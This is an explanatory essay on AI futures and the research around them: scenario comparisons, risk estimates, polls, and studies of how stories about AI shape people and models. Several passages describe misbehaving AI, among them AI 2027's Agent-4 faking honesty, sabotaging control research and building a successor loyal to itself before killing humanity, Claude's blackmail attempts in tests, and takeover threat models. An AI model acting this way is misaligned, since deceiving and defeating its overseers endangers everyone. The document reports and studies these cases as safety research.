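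The 67% figure may make the companies' disclosures look better than they are. In a sample of incidents whose risk type the company had disclosed, almost half of the matches were based on a general sentence about the company's AI, such as Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed". Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. A missing disclosure does not show that a company broke the law.

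Not all social system harms are structural, either. The group includes 64 cases of disinformation and surveillance, which the coding rules classify as deliberate misuse. Without them, the filings still missed 103 of the other 105, so the finding doesn't depend on these cases. The coding rules also classify each harm by whether it arose from a system's intended use or from misuse, but the paper gives no totals. The paper reports that malicious use accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 that could be matched, largely because many records of malicious use don't name a company that provided or deployed the system.

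Filings are only one way to get harms corrected, and perhaps not the most important. Investors heard little about the social system harms, but journalists had noticed them, since the incident databases rely on media coverage. When companies changed a product after an incident, the pressure came from regulators, courts or the press. In 2023, for example, the self-driving firm Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore want public authorities to hold companies to account for harms to society, for instance through fines, which would also give investors a reason to care about those harms.

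## Dystopian, benign and ordinary futures compared

People who agree about today's AI systems may still disagree about policy because they expect different futures. Someone who expects AI to cause ordinary trouble can accept fining a company after its AI does damage, but that remedy works only if society survives the damage. Someone who expects the first serious failure to kill everyone would give up almost anything to prevent it, and someone who expects AI to cure cancer worries about how many patients would die during a delay.

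### Three meanings of "benign"

People who call AI "benign" may mean that a system is harmless, that the world avoids catastrophe, or that people flourish. One of these can easily be true without the others. Cars injure people every day in countries that most residents consider good places to live, so people can flourish alongside a technology that isn't harmless. In gradual disempowerment, every AI system might do nothing wrong while people lost their influence. Even if the world avoided every catastrophe, most people could still be poor, bored or under surveillance.

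Whether a future is good also depends on who is living in it. If AI did nearly all paid work, a rich country might tax its AI companies to give every citizen a comfortable income. A man who had cleaned offices at night might think this wonderful. A surgeon who had loved her work might be comfortable but miserable. A garment worker in a country with no AI companies to tax would lose her wages and get nothing. This future would be benign for the cleaner and close to dystopian for the garment worker, so a scenario writer could make it look like either by choosing whose life to describe.

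### Futures that end in extinction

The best-known recent dystopian scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In early 2026 the company improves its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. By June 2027 it makes a year's progress every month. By September it is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 and makes a year's progress every week.

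Agent-4 has the wrong goals, though nobody meant it to. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks and could check honesty only in a few narrow areas, so the model learned to succeed and to look honest. An older model finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging the research meant to control it, and somebody leaks a memo about the evidence to the press. A committee of company and government representatives then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

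In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, and the successor wins people's trust by giving them excellent advice. By late 2029 most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and people without work live on a luxurious basic income. People grow more confident with each uneventful week. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Until then, most people in the story cannot tell their world from a benign one.

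In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. It stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing a memory, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts them down. Researchers then build a less capable model whose reasoning people can read, and by January 2028 they have a successor with the right goals. But 10 to 20 executives and officials now control the technology, and a few of them fantasise about taking over the world. The AI is harmless in the sense that it does as it is told, but everyone outside the committee has to hope that the members don't abuse their power. *AI 2027* says in a note that this ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

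Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI also predict extinction, but on a much less specific timeline. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a story about an AI called Sable, though the book's argument does not depend on the story's details. It applies the reasoning behind the paperclip maximiser to any superintelligence whose goals its developers could not choose. The argument also does not require superintelligence to arrive soon. MIRI would be moderately surprised if smarter-than-human AI were still two decades away, so its view is compatible with fairly slow progress over the next decade. MIRI also thinks that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe, which makes its prediction conditional.

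### Futures in which people flourish

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, is probably the most influential hopeful essay about AI. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He does not expect instant results, because cells and clinical trials take time and people can refuse a treatment. He is less confident about politics than about health, since he sees no strong reason to think AI favours democracy or peace.

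That essay mostly sets the dangers aside. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) considers what might happen if the same country of geniuses had the wrong goals, or if a dictator controlled it. In September he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls on the industry to coordinate its speed. A reader who knew only one of these essays could easily mistake him for a pure optimist or a pure pessimist, but the essays describe the same technology under different conditions.

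His company, Anthropic, has predicted AI of roughly this power by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%. An essay about what such a system could do for medicine would be just as sound if the system arrived ten years late.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects an enormous change that will be comfortable to live through. *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) predicts that intelligence and energy will become abundant in the 2030s and that people will adapt, as they have to earlier inventions. For this to happen, Altman says, developers must first solve the alignment problem, meaning how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no person, company or country has too much of it. He and Amodei both sell the technology they describe,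 so readers have good reason to examine such conditions closely.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom assumes, rather than predicts, that everything has gone well, and asks what humans would do in a "solved world", where machines could do any useful task better than people. This tests the fullest sense of "benign", because someone who most wants to be needed might find such a life empty even with disease, poverty and danger gone.

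Kokotajlo's team has since written a hopeful scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Rodriguez and Cox summarise a long interview with Kokotajlo about the scenario. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to ban rapid AI-driven improvement of AI, publish what happens in their research data centres, and let other companies and countries catch up. They also make the progress reversible. For example, the United States might put new data centres in Mongolia and China might put its own in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without bloodshed if the deal collapsed.

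Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in this story. In the years before, the economy nearly doubles every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid work. The rest live on a citizens' dividend and are far richer than before. But Kokotajlo also warns that governments will have less reason to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". Plan A's answer is to prevent any one company or government from monopolising AI, but the dividend still depends on people keeping their political power after they have lost their economic power.

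The team presents Plan A as a proposal and gives it, or something like it, only a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. By those figures, the chance that the world follows Plan A and avoids total catastrophe is between about 4% and 17%.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject dystopian and benign stories about AI because, they argue, both treat it as something like a separate species. They call AI a "normal" technology, but they don't mean it is trivial, since they also call electricity and the internet normal. They claim that AI is a tool now, will remain one for the foreseeable future, and should be treated as one.

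Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt them. A laboratory may invent a better model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it still needs a product that fits its records, evidence that the product is safe, trained staff, and somebody to take responsibility when it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, even if the methods improve quickly. They also expect a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI.

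They expect this future to bring inequality and other downsides like those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, so it is not entirely benign either. They present their account as the median outcome, not a certainty, and do not try to predict what comes after it. They point out that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

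The most serious challenge to their timetable is that AI developers can use a model to help build the next one without waiting for an outside customer, such as a hospital, to approve it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding or research for internal use. Slow adoption elsewhere might then mislead the public about how advanced the technology is.

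Even a laboratory has bottlenecks, though. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 each think about 50 times faster than a person, but they speed up progress only about 50-fold because they must wait for computers to run their experiments. In the 25 interviews, researchers largely agreed that AI would go from assistant to autonomous developer but disagreed about what would follow, and the interviews can't show which of them is right.

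### Which assumptions carry the conclusions

The scenarios are easier to compare by their assumptions than by their endings. *Deep Utopia* is not in the table because it assumes that all these questions have already been resolved well.

| Scenario | Speed of progress | Alignment | Adoption | Who controls the systems | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months | Fails, and the warnings are inconclusive | Very fast | A committee in name, the AI in practice | Ignore warnings, then lose control |
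| Yudkowsky and Soares | Matters little | Far beyond present methods | Matters little | Nobody, once superintelligence exists | Must stop it beforehand |
| Amodei (2024) | Very fast, but experiments still take time | Solvable | Fast in medicine, uneven elsewhere | Preferably democracies | Need deliberate effort |
| Altman | Fast, but gradual to live through | Solvable, and must come first | Fast | Widely shared | Adapt |
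| Plan A | Held back by treaty until 2040 | Probably solvable in about a decade | Broad and very fast | Many companies in several countries | Strong enough to enforce a treaty |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Methods may improve quickly | A matter of ordinary control | Takes decades | People and organisations | Have time to adapt |

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones affect the outcome. *AI 2027* does this with two endings that share every event up to the committee's vote. Besides a different vote, the slowdown ending needs researchers to solve alignment between October 2027 and January 2028. In the 2026 interview, Kokotajlo ridiculed the idea that anyone could do this in three months. If his 2026 view is right, a vote to slow down would lead to safety only if the committee was willing to wait much longer.

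For Yudkowsky and Soares, almost everything depends on alignment. If developers could reliably choose a superintelligence's goals, its power alone would not lead to extinction, but if they can't, slow adoption by hospitals offers no protection. Amodei's and Altman's hopeful futures depend on developers solving alignment, and also on who controls the resulting systems. A perfectly aligned system controlled by one ruler could produce a long-lasting tyranny. The future Narayanan and Kapoor describe depends most on slow adoption and human control, which give institutions time to find and repair failures.

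The two sides of this dispute differ less in their values than its tone suggests. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind opinions on AI from interviews on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people can recover from failures.

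Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and the software had to infer at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions. The result is still useful because evidence can in principle settle a forecast. On AI companions, by contrast, Koçak and colleagues found that values and definitions mattered much more. A survey showing that lonely people feel better won't persuade somebody who thinks a friendship with a program doesn't count.

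### Multiplying steps and counting routes

The typical argument that Koçak and colleagues extracted had five premises. If an outcome needs five steps, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 33%.

An outcome that can happen in several ways is more likely than any one of them. Suppose there are ten independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 5% chance. The chance of avoiding all of them is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 40%. That is higher than the total for the five likely steps, even though each route is unlikely.

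Much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe is over how to calculate its probability. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument for an AI takeover into six steps, gave each a probability, and combined them to get about a 5% chance of takeover by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Soares thinks the series of steps should describe survival instead, because many separate things have to go right for people to survive and disaster can happen in many ways.

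Both calculations go wrong if people misjudge how the parts are connected. Someone who multiplies steps needs to estimate how likely each is given the earlier ones. If progress turned out to be very fast, for instance, failed alignment and slow regulation might both become more likely, and treating them as independent would make the combined probability too low.

Counting routes can make the total too high for a similar reason. Suppose all ten routes need a misaligned superintelligence, which has a 10% chance of existing, and each route then has a 50% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 5% chance overall. But if the superintelligence never exists, all ten fail together, so the total chance of catastrophe is just under 10%, instead of the 40% it would be if the routes were independent. We can therefore learn little about the risk from a list of ten ways a superintelligence could kill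 everyone without an estimate of how likely such a machine is.

The Breakthrough Journal essay uses a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, to illustrate another difficulty with examining routes one at a time. RAND tried to rule out ways AI could cause extinction. It ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everybody, but it found extinction through secretly produced greenhouse gases plausible. The essay objects that an AI that could secretly take over so much industry might also be able to build more warheads. It adds that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people, so ruling out extinction doesn't make the route acceptable.

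People who believe a superintelligence would be dangerous reply that nobody needs to know how it would cause a catastrophe to expect one. They point out that a weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can confidently predict that the grandmaster will win. The comparison assumes that the machine would outclass everyone who might stop it, which is the point in dispute.

Detail is useful in a way that these numbers do not measure, because readers can check a specific claim and see which step they reject. This is much harder with a vague claim. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted it "as plausible as possible while containing the level of detail that we had".

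### What experts estimate

Surveys show what people in the field believe, provided the reader knows the question and who answered it, but they can't settle these disputes. AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. One question in its 2023 survey asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher than the median because some people gave very high answers.

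AI Impacts randomly gave respondents different versions of the question, including one limited to the next hundred years. Its *FAQ* reports that every version produced a median of either 5% or 10%, which suggests that the wording made only a modest difference. People often omit the wording in public debate. For example, the broadcaster TVW quotes the MIRI researcher Aaron Scher as saying that the median view in AI Impacts' surveys is "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The 2023 question, however, also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

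In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. These views are compatible, because a person can expect a good outcome and still worry about a very bad one.

Survey results depend heavily on who answers. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a very similar question beforehand, the average answer was 50.5%, but people who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. Surveys of researchers have a milder form of the same problem, because people who expect a technology to be powerful are more likely to work on it.

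Experts' forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are less stable than their views on extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. The 2023 survey's median date for when machines could fully automate every occupation was 2116. The two questions differ, but it is hard to see how that could explain a 69-year gap. No expert has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has not arrived yet.

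The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records on other questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly all the panel's initial forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI laboratories predicted. The panel's forecasts have since become somewhat bolder. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported that 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. But a good overall outcome can include serious losses, and 68.4% of the experts also expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

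The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median date for this, if it happens, is 2050. To count as AGI, a commercial system must do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional in the top tenth of that occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

These forecasters may be too cautious about the near term. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

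The panel's estimates of harm depend heavily on how bad the harm has to be. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The most commonly expected causes were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. For a catastrophe caused by AI that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were far lower:

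| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

"Slow" means that AI is only a capable assistant, and "rapid" means that it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The fivefold difference by 2050 and 2100 supports the view that speed matters, and both optimists and pessimists on the panel said that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective action before a tenth of humanity had died. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MIRI about much the same thing.

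Another survey seems far gloomier. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. The experts thought that, under business as usual, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of a major harm event at 62%, and the chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031 at one in four. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031.

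Definitions explain part of the gap. The survey of 272 experts counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and its risks included inequality, unemployment and environmental harm, which can cost that much without any single event. The risks also overlap, so treating them as independent exaggerates the combined chance. If all 18 tended to occur together, that chance could be little more than 10%. The 85% figure also isn't directly comparable with the 5% from AI Impacts, because it includes large economic losses while the 5% refers to the end of humanity.

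### How *AI 2027* has held up

Scenarios with dates can be checked more directly than surveys. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on a widely used programming test was 74.5%, well below the 85% predicted for mid-2025.

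The 65% figure depends on how one combines the results. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%. But nearly half of those predictions concerned computing power, and the project considers that average less informative. Progress on one important measure, the length of programming task that a model can complete, was either on schedule or a third too slow, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error.

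At 65% of the pace, the leap to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Critics had somewhat misread the original date. When the team published the story, it considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but its median dates were somewhat later. By the time of the Plan A interview, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

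The forecasters graded their own predictions and were fairly generous to the vaguer ones. The story's first two years were also easy to predict because they mostly extended existing trends. Accurate predictions of revenue and test results are evidence about how fast AI is advancing, but they offer almost no evidence about whether a model like Agent-4 would deceive its makers or could defeat them.

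One of the predictions that *AI 2027* got wrong matters to its plot. The story puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of other companies, but the project estimated that the real lead among the top American developers was zero to two months. A single committee can decide the outcome in the story only because one company is so far ahead. With several companies almost level, a vote to slow down at one of them would achieve little unless the others slowed down too.

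## What stories about AI do to people and to models

A scenario can have consequences even if it never comes true. Someone who has read *AI 2027* might vote differently or choose another career. The effect depends partly on framing, or presenting an issue so that some causes, dangers and remedies stand out over others. A reporter could describe the attack on Hugging Face as a revolt by machines or as the result of OpenAI overlooking its own alarms. Both articles could be factually correct, but the first would probably lead more readers to want limits on what AI can do, while the second would probably lead more of them to want OpenAI fined.

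Specialists rely on frames too. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals and analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found that the professionals used frames to cope with the pace of the news and to decide who was responsible for AI's effects on society.

A story about AI might change what people can imagine, what they fear or what they want done. Evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, brings up the film *Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody". But his main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job.

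### What people can imagine

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of them studying for science or technology degrees. They asked each student to describe a very bad and a very good future involving AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student actually expected. Half the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025.

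Students easily described bad futures, such as wars against robots and dictatorships run by machines, and many named *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. About a third gave a title and assumed the interviewer would know the rest. One answered only, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague. One student said that healthcare and education would be much better and that every country would be safer, but didn't describe what anyone's life would be like.

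Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". The students didn't usually treat the films as predictions, though they thought milder versions of the same problems could be real, so the gap is not the same as pessimism. It also isn't confined to science fiction fans, since only 15 of the 60 students said they liked the genre.

Vicsek and Pinter explain the gap by saying that students had plenty of dark stories to borrow from and very few hopeful ones. This fits the view in the Royal Society's workshops that dystopias are easier to write well. But the interviews can't show that films caused the gap, because there was no comparison group that had grown up without such films. Trouble may just be easier to describe than contentment on any subject, as most people could probably say more about a bad marriage than a good one. Asking the same students about the future of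 farming or medicine would help show whether the gap is specific to AI.

Vicsek and Pinter also worry that people who can't picture a good future will find it hard to debate or demand one. The argument is reasonable, but they did not measure any political effect. One of their remedies is backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. Plan A is roughly a backcasting exercise by specialists, and Vicsek and Pinter think such visions matter only if they reach people outside expert circles.

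### What people fear

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports the best-known early survey of hopes and fears about AI, conducted online with 1,078 people and weighted to represent the British population. Those who had heard of AI read eight short statements about what it might do and rated each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The researchers classed four of the statements as hopes and four as fears.

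Only two statements excited more people than they worried. These were that AI might make daily life easier (29% excited, 13% concerned) and that it might let people live forever (25% excited, 21% concerned). The researchers had classed smarter weapons as a hope, but twice as many people were concerned about them as excited (34% concerned, 17% excited). The statement that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us" concerned 45% and excited 7%, and more people thought it likely to come true (30%) than unlikely (16%).

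Cave and colleagues labelled that last statement "Uprising", but it doesn't mention hostility, so some people may have been worried about powerful computers that simply made mistakes. People also had to report both feelings on a single scale, so someone both thrilled and terrified by the idea of living forever would probably have picked a number in the middle and looked indifferent.

The survey can't show that stories produced these fears, because everyone saw all eight statements. Its results also give some reason to doubt that they did. When 622 people described AI in their own words, 25% mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. However, people can absorb an image without remembering where it came from.

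### Does talk of doom distract from present harm?

Some critics object to stories about human extinction because they expect the stories to distract from harm that AI is already doing. A 2023 *Nature* editorial made this case, opening with the demand to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes the editorial and asks in reply why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

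If people had a fixed capacity for worry, a warning about extinction would have to reduce their concern about something else. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether this happens in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They presented AI's dangers in different ways, including doomsday predictions and accounts of present problems such as bias, and then compared how worried people were.

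The doomsday accounts made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about present harms. People also worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the claim that doomsday accounts distract people from present harms, because the sample was large and the experiments compared people who had seen different accounts.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, takes the result as support for a more general rule that people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others too. An ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from October 2026, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, fits that rule. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of human extinction from AI (40% against 24%) and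 of greater economic inequality (66% against 36%). These are group averages, so they don't prove that the same individuals hold both worries.

An online experiment also can't reproduce the effect of reading about extinction every week for three years. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems.

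The larger gap in the evidence concerns institutions, whose time, space and money are limited in ways that a person's capacity for worry may not be. A parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and a newspaper has one front page. A foundation that spends its whole budget on superintelligence has nothing left for research on biased loan decisions, even if its director cares about both. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, therefore treat Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals. The result does not show whether talk of extinction changes political agendas, funding, the use of expertise or what regulators examine.

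Fear of extinction from AI might take money from other work on AI, or it might attract money that would otherwise have gone to something unrelated. A government might even set up an agency because of distant dangers and then use its staff to investigate present ones.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the distraction claim into steps: talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention from present harms. Extinction talk and investment did rise together, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both by alarming people and attracting investors. Even if the talk did bring in investment, there would still need to be evidence that the investment made people neglect present harms. Settling the matter would take records of budgets, hearings and press coverage, and a credible estimate of what they would have looked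 like without the warnings.

### What people want done

More fear doesn't necessarily lead to political action. Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, and its partners tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern rose when messages dealt with things close to people's lives, such as jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that years of warnings about extinction have not produced a lasting public movement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't easily connect the end of humanity with themselves. The result should be treated with some caution because the campaigners were looking for messages that work, but it agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that present harms worry people more.

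Legislators have more influence over policy than most people, and their access to expert advice might make stories affect them less. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff tested this by working with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each legislator received one of six emails, chosen at random, inviting them to a webinar on AI. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of a facial recognition error. Others offered neutral facts and a fact sheet. A control version gave only basic information about the think tank.

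Schiff and Schiff counted how many legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, registered for the webinar, or attended it. The stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control email, and the expert information raised it by about as much. Stories about social and ethical harm worked as well as stories about the economy and competition with China, regardless of the legislator's party.

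The 30% is a relative increase. If 10 in every 100 legislators had responded to the control email, about 13 would have responded to a story. A click shows interest, not support for a law. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT, when an email about AI was more of a novelty. The stories were about real events and real rivalries, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of stories about killer robots. It suggests that a specific case can get a legislator's attention as effectively as a page of facts.

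By autumn 2026, polls showed Americans leaning towards caution about AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, 64% of respondents to an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing "too fast", while 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. Asked about its effect on them personally, 50% called it good and 49% called it bad.

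Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. When the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI, 65% said too little and 8% too much, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. The similar majorities suggest that support for regulation doesn't depend much on how the question is worded.

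People don't have to expect the worst to want regulation. In the Annenberg survey, 83% of those who thought AI's effect on the country would be very negative said the government had done too little, but so did 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. The 43% is a rough figure because that group was only 7% of the sample. Democrats and Republicans also differ less on regulation than on how serious they think the risks are. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, while in Navigator's poll 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation.

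Poll results about extinction depend heavily on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans are concerned about a threat to human survival. In the ABC poll, 33% said there was a "high risk" of human extinction from AI. Both figures can be right, because people can be concerned about extinction without thinking the risk is high. Depending on which figure it quoted, an article could make the same public look terrified or fairly calm.

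CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using the models to harm others. Quinnipiac's poll found the same order. The CBS survey also shows that people can hold two frames at once. Respondents wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

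None of these polls can separate the influence of films from that of the news. By September, Americans had read about agents breaking into a real company and about heads of AI laboratories asking for a slower pace. Someone who became more worried over the summer may have been responding sensibly to these events.

### Stories in the training data

Language models learn from much the same culture as the students in Budapest. If most AI systems described in a base model's training data deceive their makers, a prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant" might lead the model to respond as a deceptive assistant. Researchers use the term self-fulfilling misalignment for cases where descriptions of misaligned AI in the training data make a model more misaligned.

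The idea reached a wide audience in May 2026, when Anthropic attributed Claude's blackmail attempts to text that portrays AI as evil. Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026) and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) both covered the claim under fairly confident headlines, but Anthropic was more cautious. It wrote "we believe" in the statement that Palat quotes, and wrote in its technical post that the model "most likely" learned the behaviour from science fiction.

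Anthropic's published evidence is mostly about how to correct bad behaviour in models, not what causes it. *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to the blackmail test made blackmail much rarer, but did not improve the model's results on a separate assessment of its behaviour. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's written account of how the model should behave, improved behaviour more widely. So did training on fictional stories about AI systems acting admirably, even though neither kind of text resembled the tests. This suggests that good stories can help, but not that bad ones caused the problem, because a remedy can work without removing the original cause.

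To test the cause, researchers need to train models from scratch on different texts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with four models of 6.9 billion weights each, which is small by present standards. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The third and fourth learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a temptation. The systems gave in to it in the third model's documents and resisted it in the fourth's. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, science fiction and film summaries.

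The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions that offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. One question came from the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 designs its successor. The model could make its own successor follow the developers' goals, or make it secretly loyal to the model itself. The artificial documents described situations similar to those in about two-thirds of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the rest, to see whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

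| Training text | Questions with similar documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

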